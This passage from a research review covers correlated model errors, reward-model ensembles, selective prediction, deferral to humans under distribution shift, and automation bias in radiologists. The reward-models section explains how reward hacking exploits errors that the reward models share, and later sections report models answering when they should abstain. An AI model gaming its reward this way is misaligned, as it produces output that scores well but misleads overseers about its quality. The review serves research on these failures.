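Suppose each of two models accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim in 4 + 0.36 × 16 = 9.8 per cent of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

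The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

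### Choosing members whose failures differ

A model's writing may be a better guide to its errors than its developer is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou compressed two models' responses both separately and together. Responses with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, because the compression program can reuse the patterns. They then repeated the calculation with the text scrambled, to remove the part of the similarity that came only from the length of the responses and the characters in them.

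Pairs of models whose patterns differed more were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou then compared the 200 most diverse groups of five models with groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for the other groups. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority.

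The improvement is modest, but the method doesn't need questions with known answers. It also predicted failures on tasks that weren't used to measure the models' diversity, which suggests it may work on new tasks. However, the diverse groups were compared only with other groups of five, so the results don't show whether they beat the best single model.

### What fixed benchmarks show about new conditions

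Nearly all these tests of language models used benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. The tests measure how often models fail together on those questions, but not whether that rate rises or falls when conditions change. Models from different developers already shared many errors in these tests, so an operator has no good reason to expect their errors to be independent after a shift.

The Colombian benchmark provides some indirect evidence about new conditions. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered one of its hardest questions, which concerned a 2024 ruling of the Constitutional Court. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. One question is weak evidence, but it illustrates how concept shift can mislead nearly all the models in a panel at once.

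Multiple-choice benchmarks can hide common-mode failures that would appear in open-ended work. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model got the same ten questions wrong, or 12.7 per cent of the set. Part of the difference is probably luck, since one of dozens of models will often guess the right option.

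Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of distribution shift directly. They trained a detector on the internal activity of pairs of models to find false claims that both models had accepted. On familiar datasets, the detector ranked a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one about 82 per cent of the time. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

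They also propose a check that can run on new data without known correct answers. Suppose two models are asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check can't find the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

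### Reward models create their own shift

Reward models face distribution shift in normal use. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers train it on human judgements of sample responses, then train a language model to produce responses that it scores highly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, training the language model changes the distribution of responses, so accuracy on the original samples no longer guarantees accuracy on the new ones. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model produces long, repetitive or exaggerated responses that score well but people dislike.

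This kind of shift is harder to withstand than a change of camera or season, because training actively searches for responses that score too highly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple version in which a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from several reward models. If the average score has an error variance of v, and large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the chosen response's expected overrating is at most

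√(2v ln K),

apart from any constant error that applies to every response. The table gives this limit when each reward model has an error variance of 1.

| Responses searched | One reward model | Five, error correlation 0.4 | Five, error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

At a correlation of 0.4, searching 100 responses with five reward models has about the same limit as searching ten with one. An ensemble therefore allows more search at the same risk, but searching further cancels the benefit. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to searches that learn from earlier scores, if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search. Reward hacking is likely to break that condition because it consists of finding where the errors are large.

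### Mean, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring

There are three common ways to combine the scores of several reward models. Mean scoring averages them. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest, so a response scores well only if every model gives it a high score. Variance-penalised scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which lowers the score of responses that the models score differently.

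Suppose a sound response deserves a score of 6 and three bad responses each deserve 4, but the bad ones contain tricks that lead some models to score them 9. The penalty in the last column equals the variance.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trick fools one model | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
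| Trick fools four models | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Trick fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Averaging the scores is enough to reject the trick that works on one model. Only the two cautious methods, worst-case scoring and a variance penalty, reject the trick that works on four, and no method rejects the one that works on all five. But worst-case scoring can also reject a good response because one model wrongly gives it a low score. With a variance penalty, someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large one discourages good responses that are merely unusual.

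Worst-case scoring resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent but lacks that agent's guarantee, because reward models trained on similar judgements may all miss the same flaw.

### From the first experiments to the theory of shared errors

Two papers from 2023 shaped the later research. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, also found a reduction, but some reward hacking remained. According to Afrin and Shihab, ensembles in the second study worked better when their members already differed before training on human judgements than when the differences were introduced only during that training. Every member still gave high scores to some kinds of bad response, which is the "herding" in the title.

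Later work explains both results. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training that maximises reward minus λ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour. Under ideal training of this kind, the new probability of a response is proportional to

original probability × e^(r/λ),

where r is the response's score. An error in the score therefore has an exponential effect. If λ is 0.2 and a reward model overrates a response by 1 point, training makes that response e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to others as it should be. If only one of five reward models makes the error, their mean is off by 0.2 points and the factor falls to e, or about 2.7. If all five make it, the factor is still 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with unbiased errors, training on a growing ensemble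 approaches the result of training on a perfect reward model, and that reward hacking persists when the members share errors.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reward model overrates long responses by 1 point, their scores are exactly the same as those of accurate reward models in a world where long responses really are 1 point better. Developers can't tell the two cases apart through any analysis of the scores or of the disagreement between them, so they need an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers exactly.

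An error in a single outside measure looks the same as an error that all the reward models share. If an outside judge rates a response too low, for example, every reward model appears to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, instead of two similar language models.

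Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that reward ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one large network and differ only in a final layer, and others whose members each have their own low-rank adapter. Both *UMM-RM* and a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), report a comparison in which adapters worked better against reward hacking. This fits the results on image benchmarks, where ensembles of final layers on one fixed network gained little.

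The survey also describes addressing the shift itself by collecting new data during training and updating the reward model as the language model changes. This is a form of human input if people provide the new judgements. The responses they rate could be chosen by how much the reward models disagree about them. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving tested this method in 2022 and found that it did no better than random choice, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

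## Experiments on whether systems recognise the cases they should hand over

A person can correct only the errors that reach them. To test whether a system hands over the right cases, researchers have a model answer every case in a test set, rank the cases by the model's confidence, and calculate the selective risk (the error rate on the cases the model keeps) at each level of coverage (the share of cases it keeps). They call this selective prediction. Most of these experiments leave the person out or simulate one who is usually right, so they test how well the system chooses which cases to hand over, not how well a person judges them.

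### What confident errors do

The table shows the selective risk of a hypothetical classifier on 100 familiar cases and 100 shifted ones. In the ideal order, every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

| Coverage | Familiar cases | Familiar, ideal order | Shifted cases | Shifted, ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| 75% | 11% | 0% | 39% | 20% |
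| 100% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

On familiar cases, handing over the less confident half reduces the risk from 20 to 6 per cent, and the person sees 17 of the 20 errors. After the shift, the system is as confident in many of its errors as in its right answers, so handing over the less confident half reduces the risk only from 40 to 38 per cent. The person sees 21 of the 40 errors, about as many as in a random sample of 50 cases.

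The ideal columns follow a formula from Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. If a model's overall accuracy is a, its accuracy at coverage c can reach 100 per cent when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. They attribute the shortfall from this ideal to causes including ambiguous cases, a weak model, a wrong ranking and distribution shift.

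Rabanser and Papernot also show that rescaling a model's confidence, as temperature scaling does, barely reduces the shortfall because it rarely changes how the cases rank by confidence. With a fixed threshold, lowering the confidence makes the system hand over more cases but does not improve its choice of cases.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured how far accuracy fell below the ideal at a given coverage, using CIFAR-10 pictures with five levels of corruption and tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. The gap grew as the shift became stronger. In an extreme case from the satellite-image study, Lehmann and colleagues found that models answered nearly every case under the heaviest cloud, even though they were right only 15 per cent of the time.

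### Questions from unfamiliar sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test on text in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. Half of their test questions came from the same dataset and half from one of five others, such as a set of trivia questions. When the model's confidence was 60 per cent, it was right about 80 per cent of the time on familiar questions and 45 per cent on unfamiliar ones. A single confidence threshold therefore allowed the model to answer too many unfamiliar questions.

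Handing over every unfamiliar question would have been wasteful, because the model answered between 18 and 48 per cent of them correctly, depending on the dataset. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the first one is right. The calibrator used the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it partly on questions from one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on questions from another.

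The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80 per cent accuracy. The methods based on Monte Carlo dropout ran the model 30 times.

| Basis for handing over questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Variance across dropout runs | 24.5% |
| The model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar questions | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% |
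| Average confidence across dropout runs | 57.5% |
| The same calibrator with dropout results added | 60.0% |
| Ideal order | 74.9% |

Disagreement between runs was by far the worst signal, although average confidence across the same runs was one of the best. The calibrator performed almost as well as that average without needing the 30 runs. It helped most when the unfamiliar questions in its training resembled those in the test, and hardly at all when the test questions all came from one source. If developers already have examples from the new source, training the main model on them works better. All the methods remained far from the ideal, though some apparent errors were acceptable answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong.

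### Groups that lose from abstention

Abstention can improve a model's average performance while harming a particular group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets that contain misleading shortcuts. In one, the model has to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed.

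Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but on photographs sorted by hair colour it lowered accuracy for the group on which the model was already least accurate. On a dataset about how two sentences relate, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

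Jones and colleagues explain this using each answer's margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 means a probability of 50 per cent and 1 about 88 per cent. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

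| | Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 84% | 96% |
| Group B | −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

In group B, most confident answers are wrong, so the threshold removes more right answers than it should. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and similar distributions, abstention helps a group that starts above 50 per cent accuracy and hurts one that starts below it.

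A distribution shift can be as simple as group B becoming more common. For example, a hospital that begins to screen people without symptoms will see more patients who have fluid but no tube. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they used a training method that makes accuracy similar across groups, but developers must know the groups in advance to use this method.

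### An ensemble that refers most of a new dataset

A medical ensemble referred many more cases to radiologists under distribution shift. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained a deep ensemble of five networks to judge whether thyroid lumps are malignant. Their rule sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the probability of cancer is neither low nor high. Otherwise, it suggests no biopsy if the probability is low and recommends one if it is high.

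They then applied the system to a second public dataset without changing its thresholds.

| | Familiar dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 83.7% |
| Chance of ranking a malignant image above a benign one | 94% | 79% |
| Calibration error (points) | 1.4 | 19.0 |

The trigger fired far more often when the ensemble became less reliable, as a fallback should. But a system that refers five images in six saves little work. The rule also measured disagreement by mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the members' average uncertainty. This is a relatively poor measure, and on the familiar dataset both the variance of the predictions and plain confidence ranked errors better.

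Referrals would be a much weaker warning of label shift. Sadib and colleagues calculated that if the share of lumps that are malignant fell from 70 to 5 per cent, the share of biopsy recommendations that are for malignant lumps would fall from 95 to 29 per cent. Disagreement between the networks would not reveal that most of the recommended biopsies had become unnecessary.

### Learned deferral on images of the eye

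A learned rule for deferring to humans may itself fail on new data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty is too high. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in about 101,000 photographs of the retina. They checked whether accuracy on the remaining images rose as each system deferred more images. Because only 3 per cent of the images showed glaucoma, they measured accuracy separately for healthy and diseased eyes and averaged the two.

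Even on familiar images, the two learned methods chose well only until one had deferred about 15 per cent of the images and the other about 40 per cent. After that, accuracy on the remaining images began to fall. One of the methods, which learns from the outputs of an ensemble, had learned a shortcut of deferring mostly images of glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, this method consistently deferred images that it would have got right.

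The uncertainty methods generally did better, but under noise only two of the five still worked as intended. Both sample several versions of one network from a learned distribution over its weights, but one gave such small uncertainty values that setting a threshold would be impractical. A conventional ensemble of ten networks was not one of the two, although it had ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones most accurately on familiar images.

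A more realistic test used photographs from a camera whose images were not in the training data. No model classified these photographs well enough for Wundram and Baumgartner to consider a test of deferral meaningful. A clinic in that position should stop using the model until someone retrains it, because choosing individual cases to defer would not help much. The study covers only two learned methods and one disease, so other learned methods may do better.

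### Switching policy when inputs look unfamiliar

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should use learned deferral only on familiar cases and change its deferral policy when its inputs look unfamiliar. Pearson's master's thesis of the same name (2024) describes the method in detail and tests it on simulated bank account applications, some of them fraudulent.

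The switch depends on how densely known fraudulent and legitimate cases fill each region of the data, which the system measures during training. The system then uses a later month of data to set a minimum density for each class. A new application that falls below both minimums resembles neither class, so it goes straight to a person. Otherwise, learned deferral chooses between the model and the available experts. Pearson also tested an alternative that lowers the model's confidence gradually in sparse regions.

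Pearson added random noise to 20 per cent of the test cases to create a shift. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 cases when the systems sent 40 per cent of the cases to five simulated experts. A missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm about 0.06.

| Noise | Switching policy | Lower confidence | Learned deferral alone | Deferral by unfamiliarity alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
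| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low, all data | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all data | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all data | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, switching had an 18 per cent lower cost than learned deferral alone. When only the numerical data was noisy, switching made almost no difference. Learned deferral usually did better than deferral by unfamiliarity under mild noise and worse under stronger noise. This supports switching, since a developer seldom knows in advance how large a shift will be.

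The conditions favoured human fallback. Pearson assumed that the experts were on average about as good as the model on the training data, and the noise harmed the model more than the experts. On the noisiest cases, the model did no better than guessing. The experts could also review twice as many cases as the noise affected. Costs fell as the experts took a larger share of cases, but Pearson tested no share above 50 per cent, so the results don't show whether the joint system would do better than experts who reviewed every case.

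Random noise is also easier to detect than a fraudulent application designed to look ordinary. Such an application would lie in a dense region of the data, so the switch would leave it to learned deferral.

### Learning from the pattern of an ensemble's outputs

Another approach is to train the trigger on the ensemble's mistakes. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *DEGRE*, ran an ensemble on held-out medical images and recorded whether each answer was right. They trained a small network to predict errors from the highest average probability, which they call consensus confidence, and the entropy of the average prediction, which they call disagreement. The system hands over a case when the predicted chance of error is above a threshold.

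On twelve sets of scans and X-rays, the learned trigger reduced the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage by an average of 68.2 per cent, compared with a standard ensemble that relied on its own confidence to decide which cases to hand over. A smaller area means lower average risk across all levels of coverage. On brain scans that may show bleeding, three networks with the learned trigger had an area of 0.0031, while five networks without it had 0.0221.

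Disagreement between the ensemble's members probably doesn't explain the gain. Averaging hides how much the members differ, so the entropy of the average prediction can't distinguish members that are all uncertain from members that make confident but conflicting predictions. In a two-class task, both of the network's inputs depend only on the average probability, and the second adds no information to the first. Some test sets were also small. All the rejection rates on one set of head scans are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a test set of 30 images.

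The experiments provide little evidence about how the trigger would perform under new conditions, because it was trained on images like those in the test. Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution shift can harm its performance. If a new scanner causes all the ensemble's members to make the same confident mistake, the trigger will have had no example of that mistake to learn from.

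### Robots that ask when their models disagree

A robot chooses actions in sequence, so a mistake can lead it into situations increasingly unlike its training data. Robots that learn by imitation are especially vulnerable, because a skilled demonstrator seldom gets into trouble and so seldom shows how to recover. One remedy is to let the robot act during training while an expert takes over when necessary and supplies the right actions.

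*EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, uses an ensemble of networks to decide whether a robot or an expert acts. At each step, every network proposes an action, and the system calculates the mean and variance of the proposals. The robot carries out the mean action only if it is close to the expert's action and the variance is below a threshold. Otherwise the expert acts. The system then adds the expert's actions to the training data and retrains the networks.

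Suppose five networks steer a car. On a familiar bend they output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.4. At a strange junction they output −10, 0, 5, 10 and 20 degrees. The mean is still 5, but the variance is 100, which is above a threshold of 10, so the expert takes control. The variance test prevents the robot from acting where its mean only happens to match the expert's action. The other test needs the expert's action at every step, so only the variance test could call in a person who is absent.

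*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque et al., 2021) added the risk of failure as a second reason for a robot to hand control to a person. A robot may be likely to fail even in a familiar situation, for example when it has to push a peg into a tight hole. The robot therefore hands over control if either the ensemble's variance or its estimated chance of failing the task is too high. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter limit, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

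The designers set a budget for requests, and the system derives its thresholds from recent experience. With a budget of 10 per cent, for instance, it sets the variance threshold so that 10 per cent of recent situations exceed it. With a person available to help, the robots completed every trial of a simulated peg task and a physical cable task, but they had trained on both tasks. After a large shift, fixed thresholds could overwhelm the person with requests. Thresholds that kept adapting to the budget would instead rise until the robot asked about as often as before, even if far more situations had become dangerous.

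### Asking when several plans remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to select a set of these actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out, and if it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose.

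The designers calculate the threshold for the set from examples with known answers. Suppose they want the right action to be in the set 90 per cent of the time and have 99 examples. They record the probability that the model gave to the right action in each example, rank these probabilities from highest to lowest, and take the 90th. If it is 25 per cent, the set for a new situation includes every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 25 per cent.

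Now someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50 per cent and the metal one 40, both are in the set and the robot asks which to use. If it gives the metal bowl 85 per cent and the plastic one 10, the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking. The guarantee limits how often this happens, but only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples.

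*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee can fail badly, though it tested tabular data instead of robots. On one dataset with a geographic shift, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell by 82 percentage points. The guarantee held on four datasets without a real shift.

Three standard detectors of distribution shift each signalled a shift on all eight tasks from the COVID-19 period, but the strength of their signals had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of reliability. An operator using them would have known that the data had changed, but not which of the eight systems had become unsafe. Retraining every three months raised the share of sets containing the right answer by about 19 points on one badly affected task, but only from 0 to 2 per cent on another.

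### Game-playing agents that call a mentor

Researchers can use games to change one feature of an environment and see when an agent asks for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Danesh and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin is always at the far end of the level, so an agent can succeed by ignoring the coin and running to the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent tends to run past it.

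Trinh and colleagues let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when to do so. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had made its mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin, so a level with a misplaced coin looked normal to the agent until it reached the end and found nothing there. Plaut and colleagues' theory does not solve this problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs.

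The agent's task is harder still if it has never worked with the expert it can hand over to. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this case. The agent has to learn when to give up control without any contact with the expert during training, and then works with a simulated expert in new environments. This resembles real deployment more closely than tests in which the agent can practise asking, but the simulated expert, unlike a human, is always available and never loses concentration.

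### Language models that abstain or ask

A language model can ask a question or decline to answer in ordinary words, without a separate trigger. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tests whether models do so when they should. It combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not simply answer, such as those with unknown answers, missing necessary details or false premises. Some questions concern information that has gone out of date, so they test concept shift.

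The 20 models in the study often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models were little better. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. Carefully written instructions helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but they show that a model can improve at solving problems without improving at judging when to abstain.

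Recognising a question that nobody could answer is also different from recognising that one's own answer is likely to be wrong. Kamath and colleagues found little connection between the two. Their confidence methods scored about 54 per cent on a test that included unanswerable questions, compared with 49 per cent for always giving the more common response. Training the model on unanswerable questions hardly improved its choice of which answerable questions to hand over. A good score on AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask for help with an unfamiliar task that does have an answer.

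In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so its requests are a substantial part of human oversight in this setting. But a count of requests includes needless questions and omits cases where the agent should have asked but carried on. Measuring those missed cases would require reviewing a sample of the work that the agent completed without asking.

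## Experiments on the people who take over

Handing over the right cases helps only if the person who receives them does better than the system would have. The broadest evidence on how well people and AI work together comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI combination with the person alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. It measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

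The combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
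| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Combining people with an AI helped most clearly when the person performed better than the AI. In one set of experiments with the same design, people alone classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 95 per cent on the birds and 88 per cent on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

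These results are only indirect evidence about deferral. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas a deferral system divides the cases between the person and the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative.

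The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, which is encouraging for deferral, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

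If a shift harms the model but not the person, the person could become the stronger of the two on a task where the AI used to be. The average results suggest that combining them would then help, but only if the person notices that the AI has become less reliable.

### Automation bias

People often fail to notice when a model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

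| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design imitates one effect of a distribution shift, since the radiologists saw a run of good advice before the advice got worse, though the type of mammogram did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

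AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study from the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system's marks on the images. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent with the AI, and the readers looked at the images slightly less closely. But on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared more patients with the AI than without it.

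False marks from an AI can mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, down from 63 per cent without AI. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent.

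The Nottingham result matters more for human fallback, because it shows that people can treat the absence of an alarm as advice. Someone supervising a system that asks for help when it is uncertain may take the lack of a request as a sign that all is well, even when a shift has left the system confidently wrong.

### Misses when targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the original laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

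Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found much the same in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to only about 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the second session was a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that they should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

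A fallback that produces many false alarms creates this problem for whoever reviews its alarms. In the earlier anomaly detector example, 1.9 per cent of the flagged inputs were real anomalies. At that frequency, the laboratory results suggest that a reviewer might miss between a sixth and a third of the real anomalies. The reviewer's overall error rate would not reveal this, because even someone who dismissed every flagged input would be wrong on only 1.9 per cent of them.

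Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications. They found that rarity did not reliably change how well people can tell targets from other things, but it sharply raised the amount of evidence people need before they report a target (g = 1.80). Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the average is probably somewhat too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. The right remedy depends on who is correct, because changing what people expect to find would not necessarily keep their minds on the task.

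### When cancer becomes more common

Few experiments on human fallback change the data that people see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) does so in a way that resembles a large label shift. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women who had cancer. Nobody told them how common cancer was. They worked in pairs without AI, then repeated the task at least six weeks later with a commercial AI whose threshold suited ordinary screening. The table compares their decisions with those other radiologists had originally made during normal screening.

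| | Cancers missed (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 147 | 6 |
| Half the cases are cancer, no AI | 72 | 124 |
| Half the cases are cancer, with AI | 95 | 53 |

Without AI, the radiologists missed half as many cancers as the original readers and recalled far more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became readier to report it. That is the right direction to adjust for such a label shift. The AI's threshold stayed the same, and using the AI moved the radiologists part of the way back towards the standards of ordinary screening.

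With the AI, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so it did more harm than good if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as a needless recall. The comparison with the original readers is less reliable because those readers were different people and knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

This finding is also a reason to make deferral selective. If a system refers only cases with a substantial chance of being positive, the person sees targets often instead of rarely, and is likely to find more of them but also to raise more false alarms.

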